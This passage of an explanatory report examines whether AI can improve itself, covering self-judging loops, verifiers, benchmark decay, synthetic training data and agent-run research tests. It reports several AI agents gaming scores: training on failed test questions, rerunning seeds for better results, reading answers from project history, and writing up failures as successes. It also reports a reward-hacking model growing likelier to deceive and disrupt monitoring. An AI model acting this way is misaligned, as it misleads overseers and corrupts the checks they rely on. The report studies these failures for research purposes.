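As the arithmetic for AIDE² showed, a loop that tries 99 useless changes will accept about four of them. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, the loop will report an average gain of about 5 points even though u hasn't changed. Testing the final version on fresh tasks would reveal the mistake, because the average gain on those tasks is zero. Only 60% of the 90 RSI studies in the audit reported a test on tasks that weren't used to choose what to keep.

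Fresh tasks don't help if the scoring itself is biased, and the risk of that depends on what does the scoring.

### From proof checkers to self-confidence

Chen, Wang and Qu, in their July 2026 survey, rank verifiers (anything that scores a result without a human) from most to least reliable.

| Verifier | Example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verifier | The proof checker Lean tests whether every step of a proof follows | The formal statement may not be the one the mathematician had in mind |
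| Execution feedback | A bug fix has to pass the project's tests | A wrong fix can pass incomplete tests |
| Learned judge | A language model grades a research summary | The judge may prefer long or plausible answers |
| Intrinsic signal | A model rates its confidence in its own answer | The model may be confident and wrong |

The less reliable verifiers cover more tasks. A proof checker works only on mathematics and software written in a formal language, while a language model can score almost any kind of work. Researchers can test a GPU kernel by running it, but when they need to decide whether a surprising result deserves another month of work, the best verifier they have is usually a model trained to judge results.

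Across the papers in the survey, self-improvement has been strongest in systems with the most reliable way to verify results, such as AlphaEvolve, which relies on feedback from running code. The survey also describes an experiment in which models from three companies criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds with no outside check. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%, and the models mostly reworded what they had. Adding a single verification step in the third round was enough to restart progress.

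Chen, Wang and Qu call this pattern "not a measured law", and it may arise partly because researchers run more experiments where results are easy to test, and so have more successes to publish there. A good verifier also doesn't guarantee lasting improvement. In one study they cite, a model trained on coding problems with a real pass-or-fail test got better and then collapsed within the same run, sometimes to a success rate near zero. *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play* (2025) derives that improvement stays stable if the combined noise from producing and checking answers is small enough. Under this condition, a better generator can make up for a somewhat worse verifier.

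### When the score and the goal separate

A model is reward hacking when it scores well in a way its developers didn't intend. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes an early case in which a program playing a boat-racing game went in circles collecting bonus items instead of finishing the race.

When a model trains on its own judgments, its scores can rise without its answers improving. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small Qwen model answer school maths problems, decide which of its answers looked correct, and train on those preferences. Zhou used the real answers only to check the outcome. After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of the answers, up from 72%, but the share that were right stayed at about 20%. When Zhou used the same training method but rewarded right answers instead, the judge's acceptance rate didn't inflate and accuracy rose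 slightly, so the judge's scores were at fault.

A short formula shows when this is most dangerous. Let a be the share of answers that are right, f the share of wrong answers the judge accepts, and m the share of right answers it rejects. Then

acceptance rate − accuracy = (1 − a)·f − a·m ≤ 1 − a.

At 20% accuracy, the gap can be at most 80 points, and Zhou measured 74. When the model could reason step by step, it got 84% of the problems right, and the gap was 9 points out of a possible 16. A model that judges its own answers can therefore overrate itself most on problems it mostly gets wrong, which presumably include the research problems that AI can't yet solve.

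Adding more judges helped less than one might hope. Zhou required models from three different families to agree before accepting an answer, and they still accepted 55% of the wrong answers in one run and 65% on average over three. Chen, Zhu and Zheng have an equation for this problem. If b is the bias of the judge that guided the loop, and λ is how strongly a second judge shares that bias, the second judge will overstate the true gain by

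λ × (b at the end − b at the start).

A second AI judge is a fair check on the first if their errors are unrelated, but it adds nothing if they make all the same errors. Estimating how much their errors overlap requires a reference whose own errors are unrelated to theirs, such as a program that checks the answer or a panel of experts.

Zhou found a fix that worked on the maths problems. When the judge had to commit to its own answer before using the one it was given, it accepted about 1% of the wrong answers instead of 72%. But the judge could solve about 93% of those problems itself. On a question it couldn't answer, its own attempt wouldn't be a reliable comparison. Zhou also used models far smaller than today's best and mostly made them answer without reasoning, so the 74-point gap demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't predict how frontier models would perform.

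Agents doing AI research reward hack too. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) found that how often they did it depended heavily on the task, and that different models cheated in different ways. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 accounted for 24 of the 36 cases, and in 22 of those they looked at which test questions they had failed and wrote training data to cover them. GPT models cheated much less. In three of their four cases, they reran the same recipe with different random seeds and kept the best score, a smaller version of the problem with the 99 useless changes. Rogero also recounts that OpenAI's agents interfered with evaluations in July 2026.

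Some of the newest models cheat rarely. In tests by the safety firm Gray Swan, GPT-6.2 Astra gamed the scoring in 0.8% of scenarios and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8% (Faisal, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, 2026). The gap suggests that training can greatly reduce reward hacking, but low rates may not hold on harder work. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measured rates from 0% to 13.9%, and Rogero notes that models that did not cheat on its standard tasks sometimes did on harder versions.

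AI judges are also better at catching blatant cheating than at confirming that an answer is right. In *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), a language model was highly effective at detecting clear cases of reward hacking in code, and extra hidden tests improved detection very little. Such a judge is useful in a self-improvement loop, although subtler cheating is the most likely to survive into the next round.

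### Two sets of next steps

Anthropic has tested whether its models can make the small judgements that make up research. It took real sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. In each session, it found a point where the researcher took what turned out to be a detour. Anthropic gave various models only the work up to that point and had them propose a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better.

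Mythos Preview won 64% of these 129 comparisons in April 2026. Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, had won 51%. Anthropic then ran the test on 127 other moments when the researcher had made a strong move, and the models won only about 20% of the time.

The 64% shows that a model can often propose something better when a person is about to go wrong. Anthropic picked those moments because the person made a mistake, so the result doesn't show that the model has better judgement than the person. Anthropic ran the second test to check whether the judge simply favours AI suggestions, and the 20% shows that it doesn't. The 20% also shows that the models seldom improve on a researcher who is doing well.

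Suppose that every moment in research resembles one of these two sets, and that people go astray in a share q of them. A lab that always took the model's suggestion would come out ahead more than half the time only if

0.64q + 0.20(1 − q) > 0.5, so q > 0.68.

Few researchers are wrong two-thirds of the time. The model would be much more useful if it could detect when a researcher was going astray and intervene only then. The test doesn't measure that ability, because Anthropic used hindsight to separate those moments from the others.

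Hindsight may also have affected the judge, because it knew where the human's choice led, while nobody had tried the model's suggestion. A judge that relied mostly on whether the human's choice had worked would favour the model in the first set and the human in the second, which is what happened. Hindsight is less likely to explain the rise from 51% to 64%, because each model was tested on the same kind of moment. With 129 moments, each percentage has a margin of error of about 8 or 9 points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is unclear.

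Whole research proposals are harder to judge than next steps. Chen, Wang and Qu describe SoundnessBench, a set of 1,099 proposals reconstructed from ICLR submissions, with human reviewers' ratings of how sound each one was. All twelve frontier models tested were too optimistic, and they concluded that AI isn't yet reliable enough to screen proposals alone. A lab that relied on such a judge would use its compute on too many weak ideas.

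### Errors passed from one model to the next

The judgement with the highest stakes is whether a new model is safe to use for building the one after it. Clark's figure of 61% for an alignment method that is 99.9% reliable comes from multiplying together its chances of working in each of 500 generations:

0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.606

At four generations a year, 500 generations would take 125 years, so the calculation is mostly a warning about loops much faster than today's.

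Multiplying the chances like this assumes that failures are independent, meaning that success in one generation doesn't change the chance of success in the next. That may not be true. If the only risk is a hidden flaw that either ruins the first generation or never matters, the chance of getting through 500 generations is still 99.9%. But the method might get less reliable as models get smarter. If the failure rate starts at 0.1% and rises by 1% of its current value each generation, the chance of getting through 500 generations is less than one in a million.

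Clark's figure also assumes that nobody ever repairs a failure. Let ε be the chance that a generation introduces a fault, c the chance that people or their tools find and fix an existing fault before the next generation, and A the probability that the current model is sound:

A(next) = A·(1 − ε) + (1 − A)·c

Over many generations A settles at c / (c + ε) instead of falling towards zero. With ε at 0.1%, a check that catches a fault only half the time keeps A at 99.8%, and one that catches 1% of faults keeps it at about 91%. The checks therefore don't need to be perfect, as long as c stays above zero. But c could fall to zero if a faulty model did the checking, or if faulty models learned to pass the checks.

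A flaw in the reward used to train one model can affect later ones, and OpenAI has seen a harmless case. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why OpenAI's models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. A reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality gave higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of its mentions of goblins. The habit then spread to answers without the personality, and some model-generated text went into the training data for later models. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training, so it picked up the habit too.

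People first noticed the habit because it was odd and easy to search for. An equally small bias in how a model judges safety research might not attract any complaints. It also took OpenAI months to trace the cause, and in a faster loop the fault would have passed through more generations of models before anyone found it.

Flawed scoring can also cause faults beyond the behaviour it rewards. Rogero describes an Anthropic experiment in which a model that learned to reward hack also became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Telling the model during training that the hacks were allowed reduced this side effect, though researchers don't fully understand why.

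Companies already use AI to check new models. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview in 2,300 automated sessions across about 1,150 scenarios, according to *Section 4a*, part of a set of notes on the model's safety report. In each session, an AI investigator tried to provoke bad behaviour and an AI judge assessed the result. Anthropic used to give both jobs to the previous model so that no model graded itself. But according to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, from the same notes, Mythos Preview also helped audit itself, and Anthropic found no evidence that it favoured itself.

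A model that recognises a test is harder to check. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a tempting shortcut in 34% of runs of a task. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark reduced the rate to 7%. With the same line, the previous version's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. This is a quick, tentative result from a single environment. If it holds up, the value of c that a company measures in its tests could be well above the true value.

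thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, is confident that Anthropic judged Mythos Preview correctly, but argues that fairly simple strategies could get a misaligned model through every current evaluation if it settled on them during training without anyone noticing. He also objects to Anthropic's readiness to assume that one model's good properties will carry over to the next. That assumption would be reasonable for small updates. It is weakest for a loop whose purpose is to make each model very different from the last.

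### Benchmarks that wear out

Human-made tests could provide a check on AI judges, but they soon stop being useful because models score close to the maximum. SWE-bench is already saturated, and Clark puts Mythos Preview's score at 93.9%. Near the maximum, errors in the test start to affect scores more than differences between models do. About 6% of the labels in ImageNet, a well-known image dataset, are wrong or ambiguous, so a model that scores above 94% there may partly be learning to match the errors.

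OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* gives memorization as another reason for dropping an old benchmark. Every frontier model the company tried could reproduce some of the original bug fixes or problem descriptions from memory. OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It then audited that one too, and in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* it withdraws its recommendation, estimating that about 30% of the tasks are broken because their tests reject correct solutions or pass incomplete ones. A model that solved every sound task would score only about 70% from them, so at least about 10 points of the 80.3% came from broken tasks.

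Models also found shortcuts. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain had an agent audit Opus 4.8 Max's successful solutions on SWE-Bench Pro, and judged that in 63% of them the model had looked up the known fix instead of working it out. At the AI company Poolside, a model in training gained 20% on the same benchmark over one weekend. Adams, Patankar and Martin explain in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* that the staff grew suspicious because no other benchmark score had changed, and found that the model was reading the answers in the project's history. They fixed this and then discovered subtler hacks. An automatic loop that judged the model by that score alone would have kept the change.

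Checking a benchmark properly takes a lot of skilled work. OpenAI's software flagged 286 suspicious tasks, and five experienced engineers reviewed each one. At an assumed hour per review, those 1,430 reviews would take about 36 working weeks, for a single benchmark that was useful for less than a year. AI can do part of this work. OpenAI's agents, with a researcher making the final decision, labelled 200 tasks as broken, while the engineers labelled 249. The two reviews differed most on tests that accept incomplete solutions, the fault that a self-improving system would be most likely to exploit.

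### Testing the judges

Good evidence that evaluation can be automated would have to come from outside the loop. Researchers could collect a few hundred finished experiments and find out which results held up at full scale, then ask AI judges and experienced scientists to predict this from the small-scale evidence alone. If the AI judges did as well as the scientists, the researchers would train a model to win the judges' approval and run the comparison again. Zhou's judge would have failed the second comparison. A judge that still predicted well after weeks of training a model to win its approval could plausibly replace people for that kind of decision.

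Measuring how well a model checks its successor requires a different test. A company could plant known faults in some copies of a model, train a few of those copies to hide them, and have the previous model search for the faults without human help. The share it found would give an estimate of c. The estimate might be too high, because faults that people think to plant are probably easier to find than ones nobody expected.

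The most encouraging case so far is A-Evolve-Training, a system described by Chen, Wang and Qu that ran the post-training of a mid-sized model for several weeks with no human in the loop. Partway through, new versions of the model were setting records on the system's internal score without doing any better on an external one. The system detected this and began to treat a very high internal score as a reason to reject a version. It could make this correction only because people had given it the external score, which it couldn't change.

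## Can models make their own training data?

If developers can reliably check a model's answers, they can also use the ones that pass as training data. They have good reason to try this if new internet text becomes as scarce as Chan and colleagues expect.

STaR follows the basic loop, in which a verifier discards a model's wrong answers, developers train the model or its successor on the rest, and the cycle repeats.

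Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each problem in a set of 100. One attempt at each gives about 30 correct answers to train on. With eight independent attempts, the share of problems with at least one correct answer is

1 − 0.7⁸ ≈ 0.94,

so the model gets something to learn from on about 94 problems, including many that it usually gets wrong.

A model that fails a problem once often fails it again for the same reason, such as a fact it doesn't know, so real attempts aren't independent. If the 30% came from 30 problems it always solved and 70 it never solved, eight attempts would still solve only 30. Most cases lie between this extreme and full independence. In *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, Strozzi (2026) had a small model write short programs that transform text. It solved about 24% of the tasks in one attempt, 47% within eight, and 68% within 64.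 If the attempts had been independent, it would have solved 89% within eight.

Problems that the model never solves leave nothing to train on. Reinforcement learning has the same limitation. In GRPO, a common method, an attempt's influence on the weights depends on its reward minus the average reward for all attempts at that problem. If every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, these differences are all zero and the model learns nothing from that problem, so the useful problems are those it solves only sometimes.

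### Where the tasks and answers come from

People use "synthetic data" for several methods that have different limits.

| Method | Who sets the tasks | Where the training signal comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Copying from a stronger model | Usually people | The stronger model's answers |
| Self-training on checked answers | Usually people | A known answer or a program |
| Self-play | The model itself | A program, a judge or a vote among its own answers |
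| AI-written environments | An AI | Tests or a scoring rule that come with the task |

Copying can improve a small model quickly, but it only transfers skill that already exists. The company with the best model has no better model to copy, so it needs one of the other methods to improve its model further.

Self-play became famous through AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself. In the version for language models, a challenger writes tasks that a solver finds hard, and the solver learns to do them. *Absolute Zero* (2025) describes a single model that plays both roles, using coding tasks. Another system, R-Zero, treats the solver's most frequent answer as correct, which is easy to do but can reinforce a mistake that the solver makes consistently.

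*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) combined self-play with AI-written environments. A model removes or reverts code in a real codebase to create a bug, then weakens the tests so they no longer catch it. The same model, in a second role, has to repair the code so that it passes the original tests. A failed repair becomes a new bug to fix. The model gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, more than it gained from training with human-written bug reports and tests for the same codebases. Training only on bugs saved from earlier runs worked less well, so changing the tasks as the model changes seems to help.

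Humans still wrote the codebases. Wei and colleagues doubt that self-play can replace such material, since someone with only a Python interpreter could learn every detail of Python but little of what real software contains. However, *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) reports that a model that started from random weights and trained only on the output of programs another model wrote got steadily better at predicting natural data as compute increased. A model may therefore be able to learn general patterns without human data, but it can't deduce facts about the world this way.

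### Gains from round to round

Most loops gain quickly and then slow down. *FormulaSPIN* (2026) describes a loop that writes spreadsheet formulas, and *ImProver 2* (2026) describes one that tidies up mathematical proofs. Each made most of its progress in two or three rounds and then levelled off or got worse. In *The Frontier Must Grow* (Schröder, 2026), a model writes programs in the language Lua, predicts what they will print, and trains on the real output of any program it predicted wrongly at least once in four tries.

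*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest run of steady gains. It trains a judge along with the challenger and solver. The judge learns from pairs of answers in which one ought to be better because of how the system produced it. For instance, an answer assembled from solved sub-tasks should be better than one written in a single go.

| Loop | Gain in percentage points or benchmark score |
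|---|---|
| Strozzi, easier tasks | 7.2, then 1.9 |
| Strozzi, harder tasks | 5.1, then 2.8 |
| *FormulaSPIN* | 5.7 over four rounds, then flat |
| Schröder | 0.4, then 5.0, then 2.9 |
| Chu and colleagues, checkable tasks | 9.5 over ten rounds |
| Chu and colleagues, open-ended tasks | 11.2 over ten rounds |

The two rival systems that Chu and colleagues tested peaked in round two, and their own system levelled off after three rounds when they stopped training the judge. This is good evidence that a fixed judge can limit a loop. But an average gain of about one point a round is steady progress rather than acceleration. The judge also began as an existing model already trained to rate answers, so the system had more outside help than "zero data" suggests. The system's training pairs were also often wrong at first. Claude Opus 4.8 preferred the assembled answer in only 21% of the pairs from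 round one, though this later rose to between 70% and 80%.

*FormulaSPIN* levelled off even though its data kept improving. The share of the model's formulas that exactly matched the correct one rose from 71.4% to 76.1%. A better model made better data, as recursive improvement requires, but the model had less to learn from its formulas as they approached the correct ones.

Strozzi distinguishes a loop that amplifies, by making a model more reliable at what it can already do, from one that compounds. After two rounds, the trained model solved 53% of the easier tasks within eight attempts, compared with 46% for the original. But with 64 attempts, the original solved 68% and the trained model only 61.5%. Training had made the model more reliable but narrowed the range of tasks it could solve. The original also solved more at 64 attempts in all four repetitions of the training. Two rounds on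 one kind of task can't show whether such loops compound in general, and Strozzi cites a longer reinforcement learning project, ProRL, whose trained model reportedly solved problems its base model never did.

In *On-Policy Self-Training*, Sick, Hoyer and colleagues (2026) gave a small Google model only topic names, and the model used them to write its own questions and answers. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose from 37.5% to 47.7% when it had to answer at once, but only from 69.9% to 71.1% when it could reason first. Schröder's model reached 16.7% after three rounds without reasoning, while the untrained model reached at least 47.3% with reasoning. In both cases, much of the gain seems to come from giving the model quicker access to ability it already had. Quicker access doesn't explain all of the gain, because Sick and colleagues' model also improved by 8.2 points on school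 maths when it could reason first. But they concede that their method "can only amplify existing knowledge".

### Learning from problems the model can't solve

In some training loops, a model can learn even when all its attempts fail. Schröder's model can because the interpreter prints the right answer. Most verifiers can't provide the right answer. A test suite, for example, can reject a bug fix but can't write a better one.

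Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, instead had a model write an easier, related theorem for each one it couldn't prove, and used the proof checker Lean to mark the proofs. Over a long run, this solved almost 10% of the 1,346 problems that ordinary reinforcement learning had never solved. But when the model was rewarded only for the difficulty of its theorems, it learned to write long, convoluted ones, and over 80% of its theorems ended in a string of alternatives joined by "or". Having a fixed copy of the original model score the theorems for relevance and clarity prevented this.

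After 200 rounds, this model of 7 billion weights had solved more of the problems than a related model of 671 billion weights did with four attempts at each. The small model had by then made about 1,600 attempts at each problem, so the result reflects the number of attempts more than the model's ability. Bailey and colleagues' fitted curve levels off at about 67% of the problem set, even though the verifier makes almost no mistakes.

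Faster growth is possible in theory. Chen and Li (2026) prove in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* that self-play can expand the set of proved theorems exponentially if theorems are well enough connected to one another. But most of the new theorems could be convoluted and teach the model little.

Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO) gets more out of each failure. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, start from the fact that a failed program often comes with an explanation, such as an error message about dividing by zero. The model first attempts the problem x. Then the same model, now with the feedback f in front of it, rereads the attempt and gives a new probability for each token y. The training signal for that token is

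log [ p(y | x, f) / p(y | x) ],

where both probabilities also take the earlier tokens into account. The signal is negative where the feedback makes a token look like a mistake and positive where it makes the token look better. GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same credit or blame, whereas SDPO can pick out the line that divided by zero.

On competitive programming problems, SDPO reached 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for an improved version of GRPO, and needed a quarter as many attempts to match GRPO's final score. But when Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) retested SDPO and a related method in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, the gains did not consistently carry over to new problems. They attribute most of the gains to overfitting or to the transfer of reasoning habits the model already had. SDPO may still be a good way to learn a particular set of tasks faster, but that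 is less useful for recursive self-improvement, which has to produce a more generally capable successor. Researchers have also used SDPO to test whether AI can rediscover a published method.

### Model collapse

Training on generated data can also make models worse. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues described model collapse, in which models that train on their predecessors' output lose quality and variety with each generation. *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (2025) describes the eventual outputs as all alike and often meaningless. Rare material is the most easily lost. Suppose one document in a thousand covers an obscure programming language. If the next model trains on 1,000 documents sampled from the current one, there is a 37% chance that none of them covers the language, in which case later models can't recover it from those documents.

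The worst results come from replacing all the old data in every generation. Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued the same year that developers could avoid collapse by keeping the real data and adding generated data to it. A simple case shows why. Suppose a model has to learn a single number, an average, and each equal-sized batch of data adds a random error with variance v. If each generation trains only on the previous one's output, the errors add up to a variance of n·v after n generations. If every batch stays in the pool, the newest is only 1/n of the total, and the variance is

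v · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) < 1.65 · v.

After 100 generations, the variance is 100v with replacement but less than 1.65v with accumulation.

Recent papers still disagree about how much real data is enough to prevent collapse. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that, in a simple statistical model, collapse is inevitable when synthetic data fully replaces real data, and argues that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse. Some of the disagreement is over what "collapse" means. *Context Collapse* (2026) lists several of the eight definitions in use, which range from any increase in error to a rapid and critical breakdown. Even when all the real data is kept, its share of the training data can shrink, as in the experiments in *ForTIFAI* (2025), where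 it falls to about 15% by the sixth stage.

Self-improvement loops differ from the classic collapse experiments because they filter the data. A program that rejects wrong answers adds information that the model didn't have. But a filter that checks only correctness can't restore variety. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) shows that self-distillation can make likely answers even more likely. Strozzi's model may have a mild form of the same problem, since it did worse than the original when both had 64 attempts.

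### What companies do

When GPT-5 launched in 2025, OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck said that the model "foreshadows a recursive self-improvement loop", Transformer reported. In such a loop, one model helps generate the data for the next. The goblin case later confirmed that OpenAI trains on some model-written text, and at least one employee of a frontier company has used AI tools to make training environments. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, a system that proves theorems, uses a fixed Gemini model to write its practice problems, according to Bailey and colleagues. These examples show that companies use generated data for real systems, but not how much of the next model's improvement came from the previous model being better at generating that data.

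Generated data may also lack information about the world. Ege Erdil, co-founder of Mechanize, a start-up that makes training data for automating software engineering, argues that reality has too much detail for a model to work out by reasoning. Davidson replies in the same Transformer article that AI research is a special case, because companies produce the relevant data whenever their staff do research. Genewein and colleagues also think companies may overcome a shortage of good text with data that models generate by acting in simulations and the real world. Davidson's argument is stronger for small experiments, which can produce thousands of results a week, than for decisions about the largest training runs, because a company does only a few of those a year.

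### A test for compounding

Strozzi would count a loop as compounding if its gains grew from round to round, or if it solved problems that the original model couldn't solve even in a very large number of attempts. Growing gains can be misleading, however, if later rounds also get more data. Schröder's loop, for example, added 300 programs in the first round, 600 in the second and 1,200 in the third.

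A swap test on the data would avoid this. Researchers would train copies of the original model on data from earlier and later generations, with equal amounts of data and compute. They would then test the copies on new problems to see whether the later data's advantage kept growing. They could not use a stronger model to write or grade any of the data, because the gain might then just be skill copied from that model.

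Schröder ran something close to this test. A model trained on 2,100 programs proposed by the original model scored 14.6% on the fresh exam. A model trained on the same number of programs from three successive generations scored 16.7%. The interval for this 2.1-point difference runs from −0.2 to 4.6, so the recursion may have helped a little or not at all. The successive generations also used 57% more training steps in total. Training on checked data without any recursion produced about three-quarters of the improvement over the original model's 8.3%. Each three-round run took about three hours on a single chip, so even a university could afford to repeat the test with many more runs and rounds.

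## Can AI choose and carry out research?

People came up with STaR, SDPO and the other methods that let models learn from their own data. They noticed a problem, guessed at a solution, ran the experiments and decided the result was worth publishing. If AI can't do this, people will have to keep supplying the ideas, however easy it becomes to produce code and data.

Research involves three abilities that are easy to confuse: carrying out an experiment that someone else has specified, running a whole project towards a given goal, and choosing the goal. Anthropic describes a similar progression in its employees' careers. A newcomer fixes a broken export button, a more experienced engineer finds out why the network slows down under heavy load, and the most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter.

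AI is already good at carrying out work that people have specified. In a benchmark called CORE-Bench, a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. According to Anthropic, models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later.

Claude can also solve some problems that nobody has specified in detail. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of Anthropic's training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, while a person would normally have needed two or three days. But the goal was obvious, and Claude could see at once whether the crashes had stopped. Researchers seldom get such clear and immediate feedback.

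### InnovationEval

Epoch AI built InnovationEval to test whether an AI can run a whole machine learning project. Owen and Bye, who reported the first results in October 2026, asked agents to invent a post-training technique that would beat a strong existing baseline. They then compared the gain with that of SDPO, a published, human-invented technique that trains a model on feedback about its own failed attempts.

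The main test used two models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours, enough to run eight chips for about 16 days, and no internet access. They had to come up with ideas, implement them, analyse the results and decide what to try next.

Neither Sol's method nor Fable 5's came close to SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it also made training much slower. Owen and Bye estimated 15% when they compared scores at similar running times and counted only the part of the method that followed the rules. On competitive programming problems, where SDPO gained 7.6 points, 15% would be about 1.1 points. Even the part that followed the rules seems to have come from methods Sol already knew. Fable 5's technique brought no real improvement.

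Both models nevertheless wrote up their work as a success. When they got stuck, they repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the results, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of a model in training). Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out. Both models also barely acknowledged earlier work and described the new mechanisms at length, though these did very little.

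The misleading write-ups may be a bigger problem for automating research than the low scores. When an agent falsely reports success, a researcher has to spend time finding the mistake, whereas a failure the agent admits wastes only compute.

Owen and Bye also tested models that had an unfair advantage. They used two newer models that had probably memorised the SDPO paper, and in a separate experiment they gave Fable 5 the paper's full text.

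| Model | Knowledge of SDPO | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 15% of SDPO's gain after the adjustments |
| Fable 5 | None | No real improvement |
| Fable 5 | The paper's text | Still short of SDPO |
| GPT-6 Astra | Probably memorised | The highest score, from a partial copy of SDPO, but still short of it |
| Fable 5.1 | Probably memorised | Tried SDPO, then gave up after several negative experiments |

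Having the idea was evidently not enough. A paper rarely gives every setting that made its method work, so when a first attempt fails, a researcher has to judge whether the fault lies in the method or in the attempt. Fable 5.1 seems to have judged this wrongly. Executing an experiment is therefore harder to separate from exercising judgement than the division into three abilities implies.

InnovationEval has so far used only one target, so nobody knows whether agents would do better at other tasks, such as designing a network or cleaning data. SDPO is also an uncertain standard for comparison, because retests of it gave mixed results.

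Another limitation is that SDPO is a technique that worked. Researchers try many that don't, and few of those become papers. A typical researcher with the same 3,000 GPU-hours might also have fallen well short of SDPO. Owen and Bye compared the agents with a successful paper, not with people attempting the same task, so their result is good evidence that agents can't reliably produce such a paper, but much weaker evidence that agents do worse than an ordinary researcher.

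### How agents recovered 97% of a different gap

Six months earlier, Anthropic's agents had done far better in the experiment on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The question matters because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In the experiment, the score of the weak supervisor set a floor, and the score of the strong model when it trained on correct answers set a ceiling. The result for any method of supervision is the share of the gap that it recovers:

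gap recovered = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Two human researchers recovered 23% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling in about a week, and Claude agents recovered 97%. If the floor were 60 points and the ceiling 80 (invented figures), those results would be scores of 64.6 and 79.4.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, nine agents worked in parallel and shared their findings in a common forum. They worked 800 hours in total, about 89 hours each, and used roughly $18,000 of compute, or $22.50 per agent-hour. The agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment, but they did not choose the problem or the scoring rule.

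Agents beat people easily in April but did poorly on InnovationEval in October, probably because the tasks differed and the percentages measure different things. Weaker models can't explain the gap, since Fable 5 was newer than the Claude models that Anthropic used.

Anthropic compared its agents with two people working for a week, whereas Owen and Bye compared theirs with a research team's finished work, which readers would never have heard of if it had failed. Two people given a week on InnovationEval might themselves have achieved less than 15% of SDPO's gain.

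The supervision problem also left more room for improvement. The human researchers had recovered less than a quarter of the gap, whereas InnovationEval started from a strong baseline whose developers had already made many of the easy gains. The speed of feedback may also have mattered. With 3,000 GPU-hours, agents can run only 50 tests if each takes 60 GPU-hours, and random variation can easily hide a small gain. If each test takes one GPU-hour, they can run 3,000, and nine agents that share their results can rule out bad ideas quickly.

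The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, which makes the two results look more alike. Agents can evidently raise a score a long way when testing requires few resources and there is plenty of room to improve. Neither experiment shows that they can find a technique that keeps working outside the setting where they developed it, which a company would need for its next main model.

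### Other attempts at whole projects

In PostTrainBench, a more practical test, an agent gets ten hours on a single H100, one of Nvidia's AI chips, to post-train a small pretrained model to do well on a given benchmark. In results published in March 2026, the best agent averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the versions post-trained by the models' own developers. The developers had far more time and computing power, so the comparison puts the agents at a disadvantage. An agent did beat the developers' version on one narrower task, which tested the use of software tools. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or by downloading a model that someone else had already post-trained. The best agent in those results used Claude Opus 4.6, which is several releases old, so the scores are a poor guide to what agents can do in December.

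Agents still fall short in more recent tests. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) gives them 12 hours with H100 chips for each of 25 research challenges and has them devise their own experiments and measures of success. All five models fell below the target. Choosing a measure of success is a large part of real research, but most benchmarks leave it out because work is much easier to score against a fixed measure.

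Sayash Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton found another way to judge open-ended work, which they call shadow evaluation. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a news report in *Nature*, describes their test. They took the research questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was how to control a chatbot's personality precisely, and the other was how to detect faults in a certain type of neural network. They gave each question to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of computing credit, and then asked the papers' authors to judge what it produced.

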